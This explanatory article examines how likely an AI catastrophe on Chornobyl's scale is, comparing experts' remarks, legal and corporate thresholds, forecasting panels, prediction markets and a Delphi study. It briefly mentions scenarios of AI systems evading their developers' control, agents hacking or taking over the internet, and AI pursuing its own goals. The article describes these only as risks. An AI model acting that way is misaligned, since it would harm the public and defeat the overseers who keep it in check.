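# How likely is an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chornobyl, and how such estimates are made

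## What a Chornobyl-sized AI catastrophe would be

A Chornobyl-sized AI catastrophe is a single event, with artificial intelligence as a main cause, that kills dozens to thousands of people or does about $100 billion or more in damage. The name comes from the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine where a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. (Chornobyl is the Ukrainian spelling; "Chernobyl" comes from the Russian.) No accident firmly traced to AI has come near this size. Such a catastrophe would still be tiny next to the death of most or all of humanity, which dominates public argument about AI risk. Someone can consistently think the smaller disaster likely within a few decades and the larger one very unlikely.

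During 2026, several people who build or study AI compared a possible AI catastrophe to Chornobyl, in public or in private, and a few gave dates for when it might happen. How much their remarks tell us about the chance of such an event depends on what they meant by "Chernobyl", and the accident is harder to use as a measure than its fame suggests.

### The toll and the cost of the accident

The Chornobyl accident killed 30 people within months, according to a 2008 report by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). They were two workers who died in the immediate aftermath and 28 of the 134 plant staff and emergency workers who fell ill with acute radiation syndrome. By 2005, doctors had also diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been children or adolescents in the affected regions in 1986, many of whom had drunk milk contaminated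 with radioactive iodine. Fifteen of those patients had died.

Every larger figure is a projection. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, put the eventual death toll at up to 4,000 among the roughly 600,000 people who had received the highest doses. The World Health Organization's 2006 report added as many as 5,000 deaths among several million residents of less contaminated districts. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, writing in the *International Journal of Cancer* the same year, estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000. Campaigners gave higher estimates, with 30,000 to 60,000 deaths in Ian Fairlie and David Sumner's report for the Greens in the European Parliament and about 93,000 from Greenpeace.

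Much of that spread comes from multiplying a tiny risk by a large number of people. Radiation scientists commonly assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, all the way down to zero, with about a 5% extra chance of a fatal cancer per sievert (the unit of dose). If 100 million people each received a thousandth of a sievert, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year, this assumption would yield 100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5,000 deaths. The total grows as the estimate is extended from the worst-hit districts to Europe to the whole northern hemisphere, although nobody's own risk has changed. The extra deaths are also very hard to detect in mortality statistics. About a quarter of the Forum's 600,000 people would die of cancer anyway, so 4,000 more deaths would be a rise of about 3%. UNSCEAR declined to project deaths from low doses because it judged the uncertainties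 unacceptable.

The other consequences are easier to count, though the financial cost is only slightly easier. Soviet authorities evacuated about 115,000 people in 1986, and Soviet and successor governments relocated about 220,000 more in later years. The Chernobyl Forum put the cost over two decades at hundreds of billions of dollars, and Belarus alone estimated its losses over thirty years at $235 billion. Jonathan Samet and Joann Seo, who reviewed the literature in 2016 for the environmental organisation Green Cross, estimated about $700 billion. These totals combine costs as different as the wrecked reactor, clean-up, new housing, medical care, pensions, and unusable farmland and forest. They also convert the prices of a planned economy into dollars, so they are rough, but all of them are well above $100 billion.

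Chornobyl's financial cost easily meets the definition at the start of this section. Its death toll barely reaches "dozens" if we count only deaths within a year of the accident, but it is in the thousands or tens of thousands if we include cancers that a model predicts but no doctor can attribute to the accident. Anyone who forecasts "a Chornobyl" has to specify which count they mean.

### An event of that size, or an event with that effect

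People who make the comparison often mean an event that turns the public and governments against a technology, whatever its death toll. The backlash can easily be out of proportion to the number of deaths. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but the American regulator approved no new reactor construction until 2012. Orders had been falling before the accident, so it was not the only cause. The failure of the Banqiao dam in China in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people, but the country kept building dams.

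Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, plainly has a disaster's effect in mind. He told The Guardian in early 2026, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the Hindenburg disaster put an end to airships and that AI faces a real risk of a similar moment. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people, which barely reaches the lowest threshold anyone would call Chornobyl-sized, but the death toll doesn't matter to his point because it is about what the whole world saw.

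The most quoted version of the idea is second-hand. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, said at a summit in New Delhi early in 2026 that the heads of leading AI companies admit in private to enormous risks. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* carries his account of one unnamed chief executive, who found the scenarios so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. A disaster of that scale is "best" only if it frightens governments into preventing a larger one. The remark ranks outcomes but gives no probabilities, unless "best case" is taken literally, in which case it means that something at least as bad as Chornobyl is certain, which is probably more than the executive meant.

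The Economist's March 2026 briefing *Accelerate like hell* was vaguer still. It reported, in a single sentence, that AI bosses privately worry about a "Chernobyl moment", a deadly or ruinous disaster involving AI. It names none of the bosses and gives no odds or date. Its main argument is that the American government's fight with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, punishes a firm for limiting how its product is used and so leaves the field to less careful firms. That is a reason to think the risk is rising, but it does not establish how high the risk was to begin with.

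Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told a reporter at a conference in Beijing in mid-2026 that almost everyone in AI, even rivals, can agree that the field doesn't need a Chernobyl moment. He didn't estimate how likely one was. The reporter, Will Knight, later gave two examples of what he thought the phrase covered on a WIRED podcast. One was a financial flash crash caused by fast, opaque trading systems behaving unpredictably. The other was an AI agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps on its own) going on a hacking spree and causing an international incident. Neither would necessarily kill anyone. Knight said he worries about these more than about AI taking over.

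Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's AI, came closest to a forecast when he told The Guardian in November 2026, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he imagines an AI-powered attack on energy systems that causes a huge brownout and takes down the power grid or the world's financial system for an extended period, whether the AI acts on its own or criminals direct it. His second example is a week without the financial system, according to *AI-gudfadern varnar för "Tjornobyl"-händelse*, from the Swedish news site Omni. He thinks humanity could recover from such an event and that leaders would "sit up and take notice", so he too defines his Chornobyl mainly by the reaction. In the same interview, he said his gut feeling is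 that humans are still in control, as NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* reports.

A month earlier, the news site Axios had reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that would follow a catastrophic AI event. According to the text reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), many industry insiders believe that "a major event" will occur within six to twelve months. The executives are thinking mainly of a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. OpenAI replied that it runs exercises on many scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

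Some security specialists think the gloomiest warnings are overblown. The best-known rebuttal is a response to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched". His remark is often paired with a different claim, but he was doubting one mechanism at an enormous scale, and someone who agrees with him could still expect a bad cyberattack within the year.

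An older use of the comparison is about where a catastrophe might start, rather than its size or the public reaction. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, published in May 2023 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that the worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at an obscure power plant while the world was worried about nuclear missiles. It blames a flawed reactor design, operators' mistakes and a bungled official response. On this reading, the lesson of Chornobyl is to look for ordinary safety failures in places that few people are watching.

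### From a prediction to an estimate

A few terms are needed to describe what these remarks lack. Probability in these forecasts means a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the next twenty years many times and count the disasters. A forecaster who says 10% should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. The threshold is the number of deaths or amount of damage an event must reach to count, and the horizon is the period in which it must happen. The yearly rate is the expected number of such events per year, and it makes forecasts with different horizons comparable. If the rate stays constant at λ and one event does not make the next more or less likely, the chance of at least one event in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). A 10% chance over twenty years then corresponds to a rate of about 0.005 a year, or one event in roughly 190 years. A 10% chance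 within a single year corresponds to a rate of about 0.105, twenty times as high. The rate of AI accidents is unlikely to stay constant while the technology changes so quickly, so the formula only puts forecasts in a common unit and doesn't describe how risk changes from year to year.

Hinton's remark covers early November 2026 to the end of 2027, or about fourteen months. It gives two examples instead of a threshold, and no probability. Its only indication of likelihood is the verb, which reporters changed. Hinton said "we'll see", Omni wrote that AI will *probably* trigger such an event, and NDTV wrote that AI *might* trigger a temporary blackout. If a reader takes these to mean 95%, 60% and 20% over fourteen months, the corresponding rates are about 2.6, 0.8 and 0.2 events per year, so the highest is more than ten times the lowest.

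Other statements also changed in retelling, and a numerical estimate would have been harder to distort. Axios wrote that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. NDTV weakened this to some of them considering it a serious possibility, and changed the "many" insiders who gave a timeframe of six to twelve months to "several". Futurism instead strengthened the claim, writing that for tech leaders a Chernobyl-style crisis was no longer a matter of if but of when, which *Accelerate like hell* does not claim.

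Even a numerical estimate would need an explanation of how it was reached. Axios does not say how many insiders its reporters spoke to, how they chose them, or whether any of them had a definition of "a major event" before answering. If "believe" means at least an even chance, the insiders' estimate implies at least 0.7 events per year on the twelve-month reading and 1.4 on the six-month one, but the event could be anything from a bank going offline for a weekend to a continent losing power. The insiders also have a stake in how Washington responds. According to Axios, the companies' planning focuses on educating members of Congress, and executives want to shape the laws that would follow a first disaster. That does not make them wrong. They see unreleased models and unpublished failures, so their alarm is a reason for outsiders to raise their own estimates somewhat, though a remark to a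 journalist is not enough to determine by how much.

### Definitions in company policies and laws

AI companies and legislators have set thresholds for catastrophe in documents written for another purpose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what safeguards they need. Its April 2025 version defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, from December 2023, gave a similar dollar figure but referred only to severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, and required that an AI model directly cause the devastation. Anthropic has revised that policy several times and loosened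 it in February 2026, a change that *Accelerate like hell* describes as watering down. The 2023 wording is therefore evidence of what the company first had in mind, but not a guide to its current obligations.

Lawmakers have set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is roughly one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul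 negotiated amendments before signing the act that December, which brought it much closer to California's law.

| Definition | People | Money | Chornobyl by people | Chornobyl by money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chornobyl-sized catastrophe | dozens to thousands dead | about $100 billion or more | yes, barely on early deaths | yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions | only with later cancers | yes |
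| Anthropic, September 2023 | thousands dead | hundreds of billions | only with projected deaths | yes |
| California, SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | yes, through the injured | yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | $1 billion or more | yes, through the injured | yes |

The Chornobyl accident passes every financial test. It passes the two legal tests for harm to people only because they count serious injuries as well as deaths. The thirty early deaths fall short of both thresholds, but counting the 134 patients with radiation sickness puts the accident over them. Whether it passes OpenAI's test for harm to people depends on how one treats the later cancers, including thousands of thyroid cases that surgeons mostly treated successfully. The financial thresholds in the company policies are at least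 a hundred times higher than those in the laws. Far more events would meet the laws' lower thresholds, so the probability of a "catastrophic risk" as California defines it cannot be used as the probability of a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe, and the difference could be large.

The laws also restrict how the harm can come about. Under SB 53, it counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. Knight's flash crash probably wouldn't count, since a trading system that misjudges the market commits no crime and evades no one's control. Hinton's blackout would count if the AI acted alone, but probably not if a criminal directed it at each step.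 The money test also refers to damage to property, and lawyers could argue over whether a week of frozen payments qualifies.

The blackout also shows how a frightening event can fall far short of the $100 billion threshold. In August 2003 a failure that didn't involve AI cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, for up to four days in places. The official American and Canadian inquiry cited costs in the United States of $4 billion to $10 billion, at most a tenth of the threshold. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, in a 2012 paper in the journal *Epidemiology*, compared mortality in New York City during the outage with what they would have expected at that time of year, and found about 90 extra deaths, enough to count as "dozens". But a witness would have blamed hardly any of those deaths on the grid, and if a forecasting question counted only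 deaths that officials attribute to the event, the blackout might not meet either threshold.

It can also be hard to judge whether AI was "a main cause" of an event. Futurism reports that the American military killed more than 160 people, dozens of them children, when it struck an elementary school in the first hours of the war with Iran. It adds that the Pentagon was reportedly using Claude to select targets, but that the military has refused to say whether AI played a part in planning this strike. The death toll is well above the lower threshold, but outsiders don't know whether AI was involved. Even if they knew it was, they could dispute whether it was a main cause, because people approved the strike and carried it out. If operators wrecked a reactor in an exact repeat of 1986 because an AI system had mistakenly given them bad advice, the accident would match Chornobyl's death toll and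 cost but still fall outside all the routes to harm in SB 53.

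## What forecasting panels and prediction platforms estimate

The closest existing estimate for a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, surveys this group of experts roughly every month. In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The experts' median answer was 62%, according to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median was 70% among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and 35% among members of the public.

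These high estimates apply only to events on the scale of Chornobyl. The same experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, about a thirtieth of the chance they gave to the smaller event.

An event counts if it reaches either the threshold of fifty deaths or the threshold of $100 billion in losses, and the death threshold is much easier to reach. One passenger plane crash could kill fifty people, while a $100 billion loss is at least ten times what the 2003 blackout cost the United States. Most of the ways an event could qualify therefore probably involve the death threshold, so the 62% estimate is a poor guide to the chance of a $100 billion disaster, which could be much lower. If we count only early deaths, Chornobyl itself would have qualified only because of its cost. California's SB 53 also uses the figure of fifty deaths, but with a much lower financial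 threshold.

The harm must also come from one event, which excludes some large losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel expects these losses to reach $70 billion in 2031 and gives a 25% chance that they will be $93 billion or more. Losses of $93 billion would be close to the financial threshold, but they would not count because they would come from many separate frauds.

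### When it would happen, and how

The Institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming it happens by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by each group's probability that the event happens by 2050 gives the unconditional probabilities. For experts, these are 0.62 × 0.25, or about 15%, by 2031 and 0.62 × 0.5, or 31%, by 2035. For superforecasters, they are about 17% and 35%.

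These products are only approximate, because multiplying medians does not generally give the median of the individual products. Suppose three forecasters give 20%, 60% and 90% for the event by 2050. Asked how much of that chance falls before 2035, one says 20%, one 50% and one 80%. Multiplying the medians gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. But if the first forecaster said 50%, the second 20% and the third 80%, their individual chances by 2035 are 10%, 12% and 72%, with a median of 12%. If they said 20%, 80% and 50% respectively, the chances are 4%, 48% and 45%, with a median of 45%. Calculating the exact median therefore requires the individual answers. The Institute used them for a related question, the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI, by calculating each respondent's ratio and then taking the median.

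Half of the experts' probability falls in roughly the first nine of the twenty-four years. The timing question is about the first such event, and a constant chance of about 4% a year would produce nearly the same dates, so the experts don't necessarily expect the danger to peak soon. It is odd that their answers imply so little growth in the risk, since AI will presumably run much more of the world in 2045 than in 2028. The forecasters may expect safeguards to keep up, or they may have picked plausible-sounding years without working out the yearly risk these implied.

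Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranking reflects how often forecasters expected each cause, not how probable each one is. Stephen Casper of MIT told the Harvard Gazette, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), that developers' safety evaluations mainly cover biological, chemical and cyber risks. Testing whether a model will help a terrorist doesn't measure the risk of an ordinary mistake in a power grid or water system, which is one of the most likely sources of a first disaster if the panel is right.

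### How the Institute gets its medians

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* from lists of highly cited computer scientists, people who had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading AI models, and staff at policy institutes. They added people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI and let those they invited recommend others, which brought the lists to about 4,000 names. In 2025, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters also took part, most of whom had been in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. The panel also included about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had worked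 hard on the Institute's earlier studies.

Few of the listed experts took part, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI catastrophe, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the panel resembled the invitation list in age, experience, gender, continent, education and these two affiliations, and the main results hardly changed. But that check covered questions about AI progress, science and adoption, and ties to effective altruism could easily matter more for questions about disasters. Weighting also can't correct for a difference nobody measured, for example if worried people were more willing to answer surveys every month.

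Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. The Institute takes them from research papers, policy reports, prediction platforms and panellists' suggestions, and rewrites them so that it can check the outcomes. Panellists see background facts and any past figures, then enter their forecasts and explain them in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and superforecasters spent 90. The Institute pays experts about $167 per survey and gives prizes for good explanations and for accuracy.

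The accuracy prizes depend on proper scoring rules, under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. The simplest rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 62% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.62)² = 0.14 if the event happens and 0.62² = 0.38 if it doesn't. The incentive to report honestly is weak for the harm question because, unless a disaster settles it sooner, the Institute can't score anyone's forecast until 2051. Murphy and colleagues hope to learn whether people who are accurate on short-range questions also share a view of the long run. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether their long-range forecasts are accurate.

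The Institute summarises forecasts by their median because a few extreme answers can't move it far, and because research on combining forecasts finds that medians do well in many settings. But a median hides disagreement. In the second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%. A median of 62% for a harmful event could hide a spread just as wide.

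Headlines leave out other details too. Good Judgment, the company through which the Institute recruits its superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's blog post on the fifth wave omitted nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter, since it sells human forecasts and the disputed question was when AI would outdo human forecasters. Still, its complaint is a fair warning against quoting the 62% alone.

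Murphy and colleagues found that the public expects less AI progress than experts do on most questions, so the public's 35% may reflect doubt that AI will do very much, rather than confidence that it will be safe. The superforecasters' figure is more surprising. It was higher than the experts', although superforecasters usually expect slightly less AI progress and, in the Institute's 2022 tournament, thought AI-caused extinction much less likely than the experts did. The low threshold probably explains the difference. Accidents that kill fifty people happen somewhere in most years, so a forecaster who starts from that record needs only to believe that AI will be running more of the planes, grids and weapons involved to arrive at a high estimate.

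### Slow progress, rapid progress and a much larger disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts, under different scenarios, of a catastrophe in which AI directly kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths. In the slow scenario, AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts without a scenario.

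| Median expert, AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected earlier "warning events" to lead to protective rules. For these forecasters, a Chornobyl-sized catastrophe would be one of the things that make the larger disaster less likely, which is close to the view of Russell's unnamed chief executive.

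As soon as the Institute published LEAP's first results, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) criticized the survey's scenarios in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Bouchard objected that respondents had to choose among slow, moderate and rapid progress when even the slow scenario assumed advances that people still dispute. The Institute replied that it had asked which scenario would *best match* reality, so anyone who expected even less progress could still pick "slow", but it agreed that its report should have included this qualification.

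The second mistake, which took longer to find, was that the Institute's report gave rapid progress a 23% chance. The Institute had actually asked panellists what share of the panel would pick each scenario at the end of 2030, and 23% was the average answer for rapid progress. An expected share can be very different from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might well put the candidate's chance of winning at 90%. The Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who had talked to the Institute about it, then published a full explanation in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

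The vote-share error doesn't affect the figures in the table, because in Wave 9 panellists took each scenario as given and forecast what would follow. Bouchard's objection still partly applies, because one scenario label has to cover both a world where AI stalls altogether and one where it becomes a capable assistant. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because at most one of the scenarios will come true and nobody can ever score the forecasts for the others.

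The Institute now also puts similar questions to AI models. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median probability of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 for an AI-caused catastrophe of this size, higher than the human experts' estimates at every date. The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The project also covers smaller harms. Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones.

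How much these estimates should influence policy depends on the size of the event. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are guesses made without a validated method. They say their objection is specific to existential risk and doesn't apply to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. Their argument weakens the 2% estimate much more than the 62% estimate, because no technology has ever killed anything close to a tenth of humanity, whereas there is a long record of air crashes, grid failures and cyberattacks, though not of AI's part in them.

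### Open platforms

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where anyone can make forecasts. On Metaculus, users enter a probability and can change it until the question closes. The site displays a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and it awards points for accuracy. On Manifold, users trade shares with a play currency called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens, so someone who thinks the event is 60% likely will buy at 0.45 mana, and the purchase raises the price. The current price is the market's probability estimate.

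In January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus was 75% that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. A month earlier, the forecast for the same question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion was 25%. The large gap is not surprising, because a failure in widely used software can easily cause $1 billion in damage. The insurer Parametrix estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which did not involve AI, cost America's largest companies over $5 billion.

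Only 36 people had forecast on the larger event, against 135 on the smaller. With so few forecasters, the method of summarising their forecasts matters. The mean was 30.5% for the larger event and 64.1% for the smaller, so displaying means would have shown a gap of 34 percentage points instead of 50. By October 2025 the figure for the larger event had risen to 40% with 41 forecasters, according to the list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023). The five additional forecasters could have caused much of that rise, because recent forecasts get extra weight, or the earlier forecasters may have changed their minds. Far more Metaculus users forecast on global catastrophe. In June 2026, 468 people had forecast whether such a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to AI.

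The Metaculus figures for the larger event are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Metaculus users were considering a worse disaster than LEAP's on both counts, and a narrower set of causes, since a malfunction wouldn't include a deliberate attack by people using AI. They should therefore have given a lower probability than the LEAP experts, but they gave 25% and later 40% before 2032, while the experts' answers imply about 15% by 2031. The Metaculus forecasts covered a year or so more, which can't account for much of the difference. The two groups simply disagree, and the LEAP panel is larger, more carefully chosen and more recent.

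Manifold users trade on whether AI will cause an incident resulting in $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths, the same threshold as the smaller Metaculus event. In late October 2025, the market probability was 25% by the end of 2026, 45% by 2027 and 71% by 2030.

| Forecast | Threshold | Damage per death in the threshold | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | $2 billion | end of 2050 | 62% |
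| Metaculus, January 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | $10 million | before 2032 | 75% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | $200 million | before 2032 | 40% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | $10 million | end of 2030 | 71% |

The middle column shows that LEAP's financial threshold is much higher than its threshold for deaths. If each death counts as $10 million, as it does on Manifold, fifty deaths are equivalent to $500 million, which is half of Manifold's financial threshold but only 1/200 of LEAP's.

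Thin trading is perhaps a better reason to distrust Manifold's AI market than its use of play money. In 2004 Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a play-money and a real-money market on American football games and found them about equally accurate, but those markets had plenty of traders and a result every weekend. Manifold's AI market had 71 traders, and all their trades since it opened came to about 5,000 mana, when every new user gets 1,000 for free. With so little trading, implausible prices can persist. In July 2025 the market gave 53% by 2028, 55% by 2029 and 71% by 2030, which implies a 2% chance that the first such incident comes in 2029 and a 16% chance that it comes in 2030. It is hard to think of a reason for that difference, and a single interested trader could have corrected it. By October the figure for 2029 had moved to 62%.

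Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* is an even thinner market, with only three traders. It covers the worst harm that AI causes within any three-day period by 2027. The traders put 64% on almost no harm and 5% on more than 100,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The site calculates an "expected" toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion from their bets, but nearly all of it comes from that last 5%, and the number is not meaningful evidence of the risk.

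### Deciding whether it happened

Each of these forecasts depends on its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Good criteria specify the threshold, the deadline, who decides, what evidence they use, and what happens if that evidence becomes unavailable. When the Institute asked how well AI would do on a set of hard mathematics problems, it named the organisation whose published results would determine the answer. If that organisation stopped publishing, the Institute would consult at least three experts from outside the panel. Even careful wording can fail, and Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because so many people had misread it.

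Strict criteria can make a forecasting question resolve in a way that looks wrong. In Wave 9 the Institute also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, although most people would call it a restriction on safety grounds or something very close to it.

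Forecasting questions about AI disasters are harder to resolve than questions about release dates, because someone has to decide what caused the disaster. The creator of the Manifold market on 100 deaths or $1 billion requires a single event that follows directly from the decisions, actions or output of a sufficiently advanced AI and would not have happened without it. Ordinary software bugs and mistakes by simple speech-recognition programs don't count. His examples of events that would count include the crash of a plane that an AI was flying, the collapse of a building that an AI designed, and a military strike that the operators didn't intend. A market crash that soon reverses doesn't count, so Will Knight's flash crash would not qualify. A blackout that criminals tell an AI to cause would qualify if they left the planning to the AI, but not if they used it only as a research assistant.

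If a disaster falls in the grey area between those cases, the creator says he will cancel the market and resolve it as "N/A". The price therefore reflects traders' estimate of the chance of a disaster *if the verdict is clear*. Many of the likelier disasters, in which people and AI systems share the blame, may not produce a clear verdict. The creator alone decides how the market resolves, though he has promised not to bet. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) complains that gamed resolution criteria constantly catch people out, both on Metaculus and in prediction markets.

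The three-day market uses a different rule, taken from the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, which depends on who is legally or morally at fault. If an AI designs a bridge that nobody reviews and the bridge collapses, the AI counts as the cause of the deaths, but the engineer does if he or she knew that the AI makes mistakes, checked the design and signed it off. Under that rule, a military strike on a target that an AI picked and an officer approved would probably not count as an AI disaster, however many people it killed.

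## What the 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts estimates

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The aim is to learn what informed people think once they have heard one another's arguments, without letting the most senior sway the rest. Nobody has to judge later whether the forecasts came true. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years at 10% or more.

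That sounds grimmer than LEAP, whose experts' answers imply about a 15% chance by 2031 of an event that might kill only fifty people. Much of the difference comes from what the Delphi study counts as catastrophic and what some of its experts thought they could add up.

### The panel and its three rounds

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, a government agency or a policy institute, or at least three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. Most had both. The organisers, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 completed the survey. The rest, at most 109, came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. The panel included staff from the Korean and British AI safety institutes and risk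 managers from large companies, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company.

The 24 risks came from a database that sorts about 1,700 entries from earlier lists. They range from toxic content and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

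For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), over the five years to September 2030. For discrimination, one expert put 70 points on level 3 and 30 on level 4, which gives an expected severity of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. Saeri and colleagues then averaged the experts' distributions.

Each expert gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The organisers deliberately kept that description short and accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies. One participant objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts corners to save money in nuclear safety. The results are therefore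 conditional on each scenario, and the organisers didn't ask how likely either one is. If the two were equally likely, a risk of 21.5% under the first and 12% under the second would give an overall risk of about 17%.

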